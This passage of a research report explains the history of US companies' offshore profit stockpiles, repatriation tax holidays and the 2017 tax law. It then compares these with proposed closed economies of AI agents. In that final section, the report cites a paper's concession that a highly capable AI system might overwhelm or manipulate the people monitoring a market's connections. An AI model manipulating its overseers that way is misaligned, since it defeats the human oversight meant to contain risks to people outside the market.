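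The minimum tax also seems to have reduced the appeal of tax havens. US direct investment in them fell after 2017, and the Tax Foundation cites research showing that companies subject to GILTI became less likely to invest in low-tax countries. Some of the fall in investment would have come from the Bermuda subsidiaries paying out their cash, which made them worth less.

Holding companies have remained important, however. In 2025 they still accounted for 45.8 percent of US direct investment abroad.

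### What still keeps money abroad

Many countries charge a withholding tax when a subsidiary pays a dividend to a foreign parent. Before 2018 a US company could often credit this tax against its US tax, but it now gets no credit for foreign tax on a dividend that the United States exempts. If a country withholds 5 percent, a $100 million dividend costs the company $5 million, which it avoids by leaving the money in place. Tax treaties reduce or remove these taxes in many countries, so the cost depends heavily on where the cash is.

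Some US states tax part of the dividends from foreign subsidiaries, and exchange rate changes can create a taxable gain. Some foreign governments also restrict payments out of the country, and banks and insurers must keep capital in their foreign subsidiaries.

The accounting rule also remains in place. But the cost of bringing profits home is now mostly withholding and state tax, so declaring them indefinitely reinvested changes reported profit much less than it did before 2018.

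Companies probably leave profits abroad mainly because they want to use the money there. They earned $660.1 billion on their foreign investments in 2025, and a subsidiary that is building a plant or buying a competitor has no reason to send its profits to the parent first.

### What the one-time tax collected

Companies could spread the 2017 tax over eight years, and almost half of the bill came in the last two payments. A company whose tax year matched the calendar year made its first payment in April 2018 and its last in April 2025. Companies whose tax years began later in 2017 made their last payment up to a year after that, so the final payments were due in 2026.

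The tax appears to have raised well below the $338.8 billion that the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated. Arnon found that it added about $30 billion to companies' bills for 2017 and $15 billion to $20 billion over 2018 to 2020. If the second figure is annual, as the payment schedule suggests, it is 8 percent of the total owed by companies paying over time, which would put that total at about $190 billion to $250 billion. The 2017 figure is probably higher because it includes another $10 billion to $15 billion from companies that paid everything at once.

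That gives a total of roughly $200 billion to $260 billion, or three-fifths to three-quarters of the official estimate. It is only a projection from the early payments, and audits or missed payments could change it, but it fits a $2.6 trillion stockpile better than the official estimate does.

### What companies have lobbied for since

After 2017 multinationals no longer needed to ask Congress for a tax break to bring their money home, and they lobbied instead over the tax on new foreign profits. ACT published its defense of the 2017 law in March 2025, when Congress was preparing the next tax bill and the minimum tax was due to rise. It argued that the law had reduced profit shifting and encouraged companies to serve foreign customers from the United States. The 2025 law raised the minimum tax by less than scheduled, which was a partial success for companies that wanted to keep the 2018 terms.

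US multinationals also faced a second minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax in every country where they operate. If a company paid less in one country, others could collect the difference. This could have let foreign governments tax the profits a US company earned in the United States, for example if research credits had taken its US rate below 15 percent. US multinationals wanted other countries to accept the American minimum tax as a substitute.

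In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries that imposed such taxes. The threat worried foreign-owned companies with US operations and investors in US securities. In June the other G7 members agreed in principle to exempt US-based multinationals from the parts of the global tax that applied to their profits in other countries, and Republicans dropped the provision from the bill. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026.

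Countries can still charge US companies the 15 percent minimum on profits earned within their borders. A US drug company with a lightly taxed Irish subsidiary may therefore owe more tax to Ireland, but it can subtract most of that from its US minimum tax. The US tax falls to zero when the foreign rate reaches 14 percent, so Ireland can collect most of the money that the United States would otherwise have received.

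## Whether a larger stockpile brought more pressure to release it

US companies had far more profit abroad in 2011 than in 2004, and more again in 2017. If the size of the stockpile created the pressure to release it, each campaign should have been easier to win than the one before. That expectation rests on four claims:

- A larger stockpile gives companies more to gain from a cheap release.
- Companies lobby harder when they have more to gain.
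- Lobbying makes companies think a release is more likely.
- Companies that expect a release leave more profit abroad.

If all four are true, the process reinforces itself, because companies have more to gain from the next campaign when they have left extra profit abroad. Economists have mostly studied how companies respond to an expected release.

### Why a possible holiday makes companies wait

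Deferral alone does not explain why companies kept so much money abroad. The "new view" of dividends goes back to a 1985 article by the economist David Hartman, who argued that a constant repatriation tax, whatever its rate, gives a mature company no reason to delay bringing money home, because the tax bill grows as fast as the money. According to Shaviro (2018), in *Tax policy colloquium, week 8*, the argument requires that the company earn the same after-tax return at home and abroad, and that the tax rate be fixed and ultimately unavoidable.

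If companies think a holiday is possible, the rate is no longer fixed. The company keeps $65 if it repatriates now. If it waits and Congress grants a holiday on the 2004 terms, it owes $2.25 and keeps $77.75, a gain of $12.75. If no holiday comes, it has lost only the cost of keeping the money abroad for longer. For a company deciding whether to wait one more year:

Gain from waiting = chance of a holiday that year × $12.75 – cost of holding the cash abroad

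The table shows how likely a holiday must be for a company to gain by waiting. A company that has paid no foreign tax saves $29.75 in a holiday, so it will wait even when a holiday is much less likely.

| Cost per year of holding the cash abroad | Chance needed if foreign tax was $20 | Chance needed if foreign tax was $0 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 2% | 1% |
| $1 | 8% | 3% |
| $5 | 39% | 17% |

Apple could borrow at roughly the rate its subsidiaries earned on their securities, so even a remote chance of a holiday justified waiting. A company that had to give up a good project at home needed a much better chance for waiting to make sense. *Foreign Cash: Taxes, Internal Capital Markets, and Agency Problems*, a study in the Review of Financial Studies, found that investors valued foreign cash at a discount and that companies with trapped cash invested too little at home and too much abroad.

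A company's gain from a tax holiday on each $100 is the same whether it has $50 million or $50 billion abroad. A growing stockpile therefore gives companies more reason to wait only if it makes them think Congress is more likely to pass a holiday.

Curtis, Garín and Mehkari (2019), in *Repatriation Taxes*, call the effect of such expectations a "shadow tax". In the $100 example, a 20 percent chance of a holiday next year means that repatriating now gives up an expected $2.55, which raises the company's effective tax from $15 to $17.55 without any change in the law.

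Curtis and colleagues modeled a company that operates in the United States and abroad and decides each period how much to produce, borrow and pay its shareholders, and how much money to move between countries. In their main experiment, the company learns of a holiday a year in advance and cuts its repatriations during that year, which lowers tax revenue. When the holiday starts, it brings home the money it held back, along with some it had planned to repatriate later, so repatriations fall again afterward. If the company thinks a holiday is likely but does not know when it will come, it steadily builds up money abroad, possibly for many years.

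In the model, the company covers the shortfall at home by borrowing. Its interest rate depends on its US debt relative to its worldwide assets, so money abroad makes borrowing at home cheaper. A company with easy credit, as most multinationals had, can wait to bring the money home with little effect on its US operations. The model shows that waiting makes sense under these assumptions, but it doesn't measure how much companies actually waited.

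Any expected cut in the repatriation tax gives companies the same reason to wait before bringing money home, whether it comes from a holiday, a lower corporate tax rate or an exemption for foreign dividends. Shaviro points out that even at a zero rate, companies would still wait if they thought Congress might someday pay them to bring the money home.

Companies that waited eventually got a lower rate. Under the 2017 law, the company in the example owed $6.64 and kept $73.36, which was $8.36 more than if it had repatriated earlier. If holding the cash abroad cost it $1 a year, waiting from the end of 2008 would have cost about $9, slightly more than it gained, but a company with almost no holding costs came out ahead.

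### Whether companies saved up for a second holiday

Shaviro was commenting on a draft of *Repatriation Taxes and Foreign Cash Holdings* by the accounting researchers De Simone, Piotroski and Tomy (2017). They tested whether companies that expected a second holiday built up cash for it. Because they could not observe expectations directly, they compared companies that stood to gain a great deal from a holiday with those that stood to gain little.

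To identify likely winners, they studied 1,582 multinationals, 390 of which had repatriated money under the 2004 holiday. They used data from 2002, before Congress began considering the holiday, to estimate which characteristics predicted repatriation. Companies were more likely to repatriate if they were large and profitable, would normally owe a lot of repatriation tax, and had seen slow growth in foreign profits. When the model compared a company that had repatriated with one that had not, it assigned the higher probability to the one that had about 80 percent of the time.

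The researchers then applied the same formula to 1,781 multinationals as they stood at the end of 2008 and divided them into thirds. The 594 companies in the top third, which included Apple, Pfizer and Google's parent, had on average a 54 percent predicted chance of using a second holiday. The average for the bottom third, which included Boeing, was 6 percent.

The researchers date the expectation of a second holiday to November 20, 2008, when two members of the House Ways and Means Committee introduced the REAP Act, which included one. They compared each company's cash after that date with its average from the start of 2007 to September 2008, allowing for differences in size, profitability, debt, investment and research. They call the remaining increase excess cash.

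| Outcome | Top third compared with bottom third, after 2008 |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term securities | Up by 4.0 to 4.9 percent of assets in 2009–2011, and by more later |
| Cash including long-term investments | Up by 3.7 to 4.3 percent of assets |
| Share buybacks | Down by 8.5 percent of income in 2009–2011 |
| Dividends to shareholders | Little consistent change |

The increase in cash across the 594 companies totals between $376 billion and $488 billion. If it was all abroad, it could be up to about a third of the $1.3–1.4 trillion that banks estimated companies held there in 2011.

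The researchers could not confirm that the cash was held abroad, because few companies disclosed their foreign cash before 2011. Among companies that disclosed it from 2011 to 2015, the share of cash held abroad rose. Companies likely to benefit from a tax holiday were also more likely to disclose. But these figures start after most of the estimated increase in cash had occurred, so they are only indirect evidence of where the earlier cash was.

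De Simone and colleagues' estimate that likely winners gave up $415 billion of buybacks in three years needs more caution. If that was 8.5 percent of their income, they earned about $4.9 trillion. The cash estimates imply that they had $9 trillion to $10 trillion of assets, so they would have earned about 17 percent a year on those assets after tax during a deep recession and its aftermath, which is implausibly high for so many large companies. Their buybacks may well have fallen, but probably by much less than $415 billion.

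### Profits moved abroad

A company that expected a holiday could also shift more profit abroad beforehand. De Simone and colleagues measured this by comparing companies' profit margins on foreign sales with their margins worldwide. If foreign margins are higher where foreign tax rates are lower, companies are probably shifting profits to avoid tax. Companies likely to gain from a holiday reported foreign margins about 1.1 percentage points higher than other companies did because of such shifting. The gap widened in 2009–2011, when Congress was considering a holiday, but not after 2011, when lawmakers had turned to permanent reform.

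The timing supports their explanation. A holiday rewards a company for the profits it has abroad when the holiday begins. A permanent exemption also covers profits the company earns later, so it has less reason to hurry.

Likely winners' indefinitely reinvested earnings, the profits they declared would stay abroad, also grew about 1.8 percent faster than those of other companies. De Simone and colleagues suggest that these companies wanted to raise the cap on what they could repatriate at the low rate, since the 2004 law had tied the cap to these earnings and the 2008 bill copied it. But the main bills of 2011 dropped the cap, so this motive should have weakened by then. Shaviro's explanation is that an expected holiday makes it cheaper to declare that profits will stay abroad and then bring them home anyway.

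### Whether the recession explains the cash

The most obvious alternative explanation for the increase is the financial crisis. The bill came at its height, when many companies were saving cash in case they could not borrow. De Simone and colleagues split their sample by risk of bankruptcy and by how closely each company's shares followed the stock market. Companies likely to gain from a holiday built up more cash in every group, and the effect was strongest among those least exposed to the crisis. They also found no comparable increase among similar companies without foreign income, which could not use a holiday.

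Before the 2004 holiday, companies that later repatriated had built up no more cash than similar companies that did not repatriate. De Simone and colleagues take this as a sign that the first holiday was a surprise. Afterward, companies knew Congress could grant another, and Shaviro was among those who expected one soon.

The dates fit this explanation less well. Senator Ensign had proposed a holiday in January 2008, ten months before the REAP Act, though the results are similar when the researchers compare cash with 2006 or 2007 instead. More seriously, their list of events that changed expectations omits the Senate's rejection of the holiday amendment in February 2009 and has no entries from then until March 2011. If hopes of a holiday drove the build-up, that defeat should have slowed it, but excess cash was higher in nearly every quarter from 2009 to 2011. Companies may have seen the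 vote as a temporary setback, or part of the increase may have had other causes.

All these figures come from the December 2017 draft and may have changed before publication. The abstract of the published article, De Simone, Piotroski and Tomy (2019), *Repatriation Taxes and Foreign Cash Holdings*, gives no amounts but reports the same main result: companies with more to gain built up cash faster once Congress proposed a tax cut. The draft's abstract described lower payouts as a sacrifice companies made to build up cash, while the published one uses payout behavior as evidence that the extra cash was abroad.

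### Refilling after 2005

The amount held abroad recovered quickly after the first holiday. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that offshore funds increased after companies repatriated cash in 2005. The 75 large companies in the Joint Committee on Taxation's count added over $450 billion of indefinitely reinvested earnings between 2005 and 2010, more than the $312 billion that all 843 companies that used the holiday had brought home.

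This growth works out to about 23 percent a year, not much faster than before. The undistributed foreign earnings of nine large repatriators had grown by about 20 percent a year from 2000 to 2003. The two figures cover different groups of companies, and the later one starts from a low point, just after companies had brought money home. The refilling by itself is therefore weak evidence that companies were saving for a second holiday. Because profits were taxed only on repatriation, much of the stockpile would probably have built up again anyway.

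### Falling foreign taxes

Foreign tax rates were also falling, which raised the tax a company would owe the United States on repatriation. Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen (2019), in *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash*, used the government's confidential surveys of multinationals to trace where companies held their cash from 1998 to 2008. Foreign cash grew to 5.4 times its starting level, while the cash multinationals held in the United States and the cash of purely domestic companies each less than doubled.

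The researchers estimate that lower foreign tax rates explain 79 percent of the increase in foreign cash relative to assets. Ireland cut its corporate tax rate from 32 to 12.5 percent over the period, and its share of US companies' foreign cash rose from 9 to 13 percent. Ireland supplied only 4 percent of their foreign sales in 2008. Bermuda and Luxembourg, which the researchers list with tax rates of zero, held 15 percent of the foreign cash but accounted for 1.5 percent of foreign sales.

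Companies that did research and had large sales between their own subsidiaries accounted for 92 percent of the growth. These companies were the best placed to shift profits through patents.

This explains the rise in foreign cash before the campaign for a second holiday better than expectations of that holiday do. It leaves open what happened afterward, because the government stopped collecting figures on foreign cash after 2008, just as De Simone and colleagues' period of anticipation begins.

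The two explanations also reinforce each other. Under Hartman's argument, a low foreign tax rate is no reason to hold cash abroad if the company must eventually pay the US rate. A low foreign rate gives it a reason to wait only if it hopes to avoid some of the US tax or wants to keep the expense out of its accounts. Low foreign taxes also make a holiday worth more.

Vuong (2019), in *Repatriation Tax Costs and Foreign Investment Decisions of U.S. Multinationals*, separates the effect of expected changes in US tax law from that of foreign tax rates more cleanly. It compares the subsidiaries of US companies with those of other foreign companies in the same country, which faced the same local taxes but would not benefit from a change in US law. From 2012 to 2016, when members of Congress were proposing a territorial system, the US-owned subsidiaries raised their yearly net investment, as a share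 of existing fixed assets, by 11.1 percentage points more than the others did. The increase was larger at companies that would owe more repatriation tax, and most of it came from 2015 onward, after Republicans won control of both houses of Congress.

These subsidiaries were investing in plant and equipment, so the result does not show that companies saved cash. US companies may also have invested more because their home economy recovered sooner than Europe's, but that does not easily explain why the increase was larger at companies with more repatriation tax at stake. Vuong's results suggest that the prospect of reform, which its supporters said would bring investment home, encouraged companies to invest abroad while they waited.

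### Who lobbied

De Simone and colleagues found 34 companies in their sample that had lobbied on the repatriation bills. All 34 were among the 594 companies most likely to benefit, which supports the claim that companies with more to gain lobby more. But about 94 percent of those 594 did not lobby on the bills.

The economist Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a law would benefit everyone in a group, each member can enjoy the benefit without helping to win it. Large groups whose members each have little at stake therefore tend not to organize, even if their combined stake is huge. Small groups do better, because a single member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign. The largest members then carry more than their share of the cost.

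Any company with money abroad could use a repatriation holiday, and most of those that used the one in 2005 had not lobbied for it. But a few companies stood to gain a great deal. Pfizer had $48.2 billion of undistributed foreign earnings at the end of 2010. If it would otherwise have paid 20 cents of tax on each dollar, a holiday at 5.25 percent would have saved it about $7 billion. The Joint Committee expected such a holiday to cost $78.7 billion over a decade, or about $250 for each person in the United States. Pfizer therefore had much more reason to lobby for a holiday than an individual taxpayer had to oppose one.

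On this account, the distribution of the stockpile matters as much as its size. A larger stockpile spread evenly over thousands of companies might have produced little lobbying. But by 2017, fifteen companies outside finance held about 80 percent of US companies' offshore cash. As the stockpile grew, the companies already best placed to organize had more to gain from a tax holiday.

It is harder to tell whether total lobbying grew with the stockpile, because the spending figures for the two campaigns cover different periods and issues and cannot be compared directly.

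Lobbying also seems to have had little to do with the expectations that led companies to save. Likely winners began building up cash in 2009, two years before the Win America Campaign formed. Those that lobbied built up no more than those that didn't, and the build-up among the non-lobbying companies remains after the researchers control for lobbying. Share prices also support this, but only weakly. When the REAP Act appeared, likely winners' shares did better than those of companies with little to gain, but the difference was measured over one to three days in a week when the market was swinging widely. Most companies seem to have followed events in Congress instead of trying to influence them.

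### Why a larger stockpile lost in 2011

The table compares the three episodes. Companies and lawmakers asked for a voluntary holiday in 2004 and 2011, while the 2017 bills made the tax compulsory.

| | 2004 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | No reliable total; $150 billion at nine large companies in 2003 | $1.3–1.4 trillion, by bank estimates | $2.6 trillion |
| Lobbying | Coalition of more than 50 companies | Coalition of 12 companies; more than 160 lobbyists in all | Companies lobbied on the whole tax bill, with no separate figure for repatriation |
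| Rate sought | 5.25% | 5.25% in the House bill; 5.25–8.75% in the Senate bill | 10–12% on cash and 5% on other assets in the first drafts |
| Revenue score, over about ten years | Loss of $3.3 billion | Loss of $78.7 billion | Gain of $338.8 billion |
| Outcome | Passed | Never left committee | Passed, at 15.5% on cash and 8% on other assets |

Three episodes are too few to isolate the effect of the stockpile's size, since much else changed between them. In 2004, repealing the export tax break gave Congress $50 billion to spend, while in 2011 Congress was trying to cut the deficit. But companies did not always get a better deal when the stockpile was larger, since they got their best rate when it was smallest.

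The stockpile's growth made a voluntary holiday more expensive. The Joint Committee's 2004 score works out to a revenue loss of 1.4 cents for each dollar it expected companies to bring home, and its 2011 score works out to 11 cents.

Companies' expectations explain much of this increase. In 2004 the committee allowed only about $1 billion over ten years for companies leaving more profit abroad in the hope of another holiday. The committee's staff later called that estimate very conservative, according to a 2008 article by Edward Kleinbard and Patrick Driessen that De Simone and colleagues quote. By 2011 the same effect probably accounted for most of the $57 billion of cost that early repatriation does not explain.

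Shaviro had expected a second holiday partly because the first raised more money than forecast in its first year. Congress judges a bill by its effect over about ten years, so a measure that raises revenue early and loses it much later can look attractive. But evidence of increased profit shifting led the Joint Committee to conclude that another holiday would lose money within the ten years. Curtis and colleagues' model supports the committee's approach. They find that an estimate that ignores companies' anticipation of a holiday overstates how much they bring home and understates the revenue lost.

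By accumulating cash offshore in the hope of a tax holiday, companies raised the official estimate of its cost, which made Congress less likely to grant one. This is evidence against the idea that a growing stockpile increases pressure on Congress until it gives in.

The revenue score also weakened the advantage that a small group with large gains has in Olson's account. Taxpayers never organized against the holiday, but in 2011 its sponsors had to find money to offset the lost revenue. The cost then fell on groups that could organize, including companies that wanted broader tax reform and lawmakers who wanted the money for roads.

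In 2017 a larger stockpile helped the bill, because each extra dollar abroad added to what a compulsory tax would raise. The larger stockpile also gave lawmakers a reason to set higher rates, and the rates rose as the bill moved through Congress.

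## What would carry over to closed economies of AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can carry out tasks, and in some cases make payments, with little supervision. Some researchers have proposed creating markets, partly closed off from the human economy, where agents trade with one another. Agents in such a market could accumulate earnings for owners outside it, who would have to decide whether to leave the earnings there or take them out on whatever terms the rules allowed. US multinationals faced a similar decision about their foreign profits.

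### Sandboxes and permeability

In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much the sandbox and the human economy can affect each other. They think current trends lead to a large, permeable agent economy that nobody planned. In the extreme case, agents would take part in the existing human economy.

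One argument for keeping an economy of AI agents partly separate from the human economy is that agents can trade faster than people can supervise them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which researchers attribute to automated trading programs, share prices suddenly collapsed. A similar crash among agents could spread to the human economy if the two were closely connected.

But Tomašev and colleagues also write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) simulates a nearly impermeable economy, in which 100 agents trade for weeks and the ledger conserves money in every transaction. Researchers can use it to study wages and prices, but nobody outside can spend what the agents earn.

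Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest special currencies for agents, which owners might be able to exchange for ordinary money. An owner could buy the currency to get computing power or sell it to pay for something in the outside world. Regulators would have to limit these exchanges, perhaps with human oversight, to keep the sandbox as closed as its designers intended.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, calls the underlying conflict the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but each connection to it is also a way for dangerous capabilities to get out. The paper recommends monitoring the connections and having people check consequential actions, but concedes that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate those people.

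### What agents could earn and who would own it

In one example in *Virtual Agent Economies*, two people's assistants want the same vacation rental. One lets the other have it in return for agent currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

Other designs would let agents earn more lasting income. In *EpochX* (2026), a platform releases credits to agents after it verifies their work, and an agent that creates a reusable skill keeps benefiting when others use it. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decentralized agent markets, also lists models, data, tools, memory and computing power among the resources an agent can control.

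Agents have already traded with real money in a bounded market. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on a 21-day event that their group ran. Users funded 3,505 agents with ether, a cryptocurrency, and the agents traded 12 tokens for a total volume of about $20 million. Only the agents could choose ordinary trades, but users could withdraw ether that their agents had not invested. An earlier simulation by the same group had 36,651 agents, but its currency had no value outside the simulation.

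Most of these designs assume that a person or company owns each agent. The follow-up paper by Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those that other agents create, to have an identity linked to a verified legal owner before it could enter the market. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Both proposals rely on ownership and liability to control agents, but Tomašev and colleagues also rely on a barrier around the market.

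Ownership could also be lost or hidden. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) notes that owners usually identify themselves when they collect profits, but anonymous payment systems could let them collect untraced and avoid tax. Fagan, a law professor, cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it if they could renounce ownership and still have it work for them. Fagan would generally assign ownership of a traceable AI to its creator, and of an untraceable one to whoever first takes control of it.

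### Parallels with offshore profits

Tomašev and colleagues compare agent economies with high-frequency trading and with community currencies, which are local money that people use alongside the national currency. They do not compare agent economies with offshore profits, so the parallels here are inferences from the US tax record.

The closest parallel is between a parent company and an agent's owner. The parent wanted cash for dividends, buybacks and US projects, but its profits sat in a subsidiary it controlled. An agent's owner would also want money for purposes the sandbox could not serve.

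An agent's balance could also build up, though it would have running costs. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for an agent currency, describes the balance this way:

Next period's balance = current balance + revenue – operating cost

An agent that earned 100 credits a month and spent 70 on computing power would have saved 360 after a year. Under the "new view" of dividends, a constant charge on withdrawals would not by itself give the owner a reason to wait. The owner would have a reason to wait if the charge might fall, just as companies kept cash abroad in the hope of a second tax holiday. A past temporary cut in the charge would make another seem more likely.

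Owners with large balances would also have more reason to lobby for easier withdrawals. *AgentCity* (2026) calls for basic rules that humans write and agents cannot change. This would stop agents from loosening the rules themselves, but their owners could still lobby the people who write them. Sun and colleagues list "capture resistance" among the properties an agent market may need, meaning that a group with limited resources cannot gain lasting control of the rules or of how disputes are settled. This protection could weaken if a few owners became much richer than the designers had assumed. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar concentration of wealth, in which rich owners buy better agents and use them to get richer.

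Conditions on how owners spend withdrawn money would have the same problem as the 2004 spending rules, because owners could use the money for spending they had already planned. Spending rules might work better inside the sandbox, where a program can withhold payment until the agent meets the conditions. The follow-up paper by Tomašev and colleagues suggests going beyond "a single, fungible currency" so that an agent's reward can depend on safe behavior. However, Sun and colleagues looked at 12 systems and standards for agent markets and found that none fully guaranteed that approved work met the agreed requirements. Seven gave partial support and five gave none, partly because some only handle payments.

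Owners might also raise money without taking any out of the market, as Apple did when it sold bonds. In *TokenBank* (2026), an agent's operator can sell investors a tradable right to a share of the agent's future revenue. Apple's bondholders could rely on its worldwide business for repayment, but these investors may have no similar backing. If an agent earned only credits that nobody could withdraw, its investors would have to accept credits too. Few would pay dollars for them unless they could use the credits or expected the rules to change.

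### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies had to pay the repatriation tax to bring money home, but they were always allowed to do so. Pfizer, for example, paid the full rate in 2009 when it needed the money. A sandbox could prohibit withdrawals altogether, even for an owner with an urgent need. The event that Barton and colleagues ran was much closer to the tax case, with a 2.3 percent fee on each trade and limited rights to withdraw.

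Offshore profits were ordinary dollars, and much of the money was already in US banks and securities. An agent's credits have value outside the closed economy only if someone will pay dollars for them or accept them for something useful. Suppose agents hold 1 million credits with a face value of $1 each, and the operator has $400,000 to redeem them. If all the agents' owners withdrew at once, they would get an average of 40 cents per credit. A larger stockpile of credits could therefore make each one less valuable, whereas another billion dollars in Ireland did not make Apple's dollars worth less.

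In 2011, a public estimate that a repatriation holiday would cost $78.7 billion helped defeat the proposal in Congress. A private operator of an agent economy would not have to publish such an estimate. If it had promised to redeem credits, the risk to its reserves might make it cautious, but it would have less reason to worry about losses to people outside the market.

There may also be no single rule-maker to lobby. Tomašev and colleagues argue that no one actor controls how permeable an agent economy is, because its permeability results from many people's choices. Owners who disliked the exit rules in one market might move to another instead of campaigning to change them. Operators would then have a reason to loosen their rules to keep customers, even without lobbying.

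Companies also chose to leave their profits abroad, and many kept much of the money there after 2017, when the repatriation tax no longer applied. The accounting rule that gave them another reason to do so has no obvious counterpart in an agent economy. If a sandbox bars withdrawals, a large balance inside is weak evidence that its owners want to keep it there, and they might withdraw it quickly once the rules allowed it.

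Finally, the barriers have different purposes. When companies rushed to bring money home in 2005, the public mainly lost tax revenue. A similar rush out of an agent economy could spread the kind of financial shock that Tomašev and colleagues want the barrier to contain.

### Terms of exit

The tax record is relevant to how a market that allows withdrawals might charge for them. Any lessons from it are also inferences, because Tomašev and colleagues do not propose a schedule of exit charges.

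Suppose an agent earns 100 credits that its owner can exchange for $100, less any charge. The table compares withdrawing the money now with waiting a year, assuming it earns nothing in the meantime:

| Charge | Owner receives now | Owner expects after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on withdrawal, permanently | $80 | $80 |
| 20% on withdrawal, with a cut to 10% announced for next year | $80 | $90 |
| 20% on withdrawal, with a one-in-four chance of a 5% amnesty next year | $80 | $83.75 |
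| 20% when the agent earns the credits, nothing on withdrawal | $80 | $80 |

Operators would do best to set the charge in advance and keep it constant, because announcing a cut gives owners a reason to wait for it, as it did for the company in Curtis and colleagues' model.

However, a fixed charge might conflict with safety. In their follow-up paper, Tomašev and colleagues recommend "circuit breakers" that raise transaction costs or pause trading when warning signs appear. Owners who expected a circuit breaker might rush to withdraw before it took effect. The tax record offers little guidance on this problem, because companies were waiting for a lower charge rather than trying to escape a higher one.

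The history of repatriation holidays is a clearer warning against one-time amnesties. Congressional negotiators said they did not intend to repeat the 2004 holiday, but companies still asked for another, and a similar promise from the operator of an agent economy might be no more believable. If the operator had to change its terms after balances had built up, it could follow the 2017 law by charging all existing balances once and permanently changing the treatment of later earnings. Owners would then gain nothing by waiting for a better offer.

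Charging agents as they earn would avoid much of the problem, as the annual minimum tax on foreign profits has done since 2018. Two proposals would partly do this, though they have other aims. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes progressive taxes on the surplus that agents generate, to fund universal basic infrastructure. The follow-up paper by Tomašev and colleagues includes taxes on excessive accumulation of computing power among its measures against monopoly.

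That paper also suggests very small taxes on transactions between agents, to discourage agents from flooding the market, and acknowledges that these carry risks. One risk is that a charge on movement discourages useful trades. Before their event, Barton and colleagues found that the 2.3 percent fee accounted for 32.5 percent of agents' decisions not to trade. After they rewrote the agents' instructions to compare the fee with normal price movements, that share fell below 10 percent. These tests show how one model responded to its instructions, so they are weak evidence of how owners would respond to an exit charge.

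If credits have no reliable outside price, a charge on earnings could leave an owner owing dollars on credits that nobody would buy. The 2017 law similarly made manufacturers pay tax in cash on profits they had already put into factories. The operator could avoid this problem by taking its share in credits, each of which would be worth the same as those it left to the owner.
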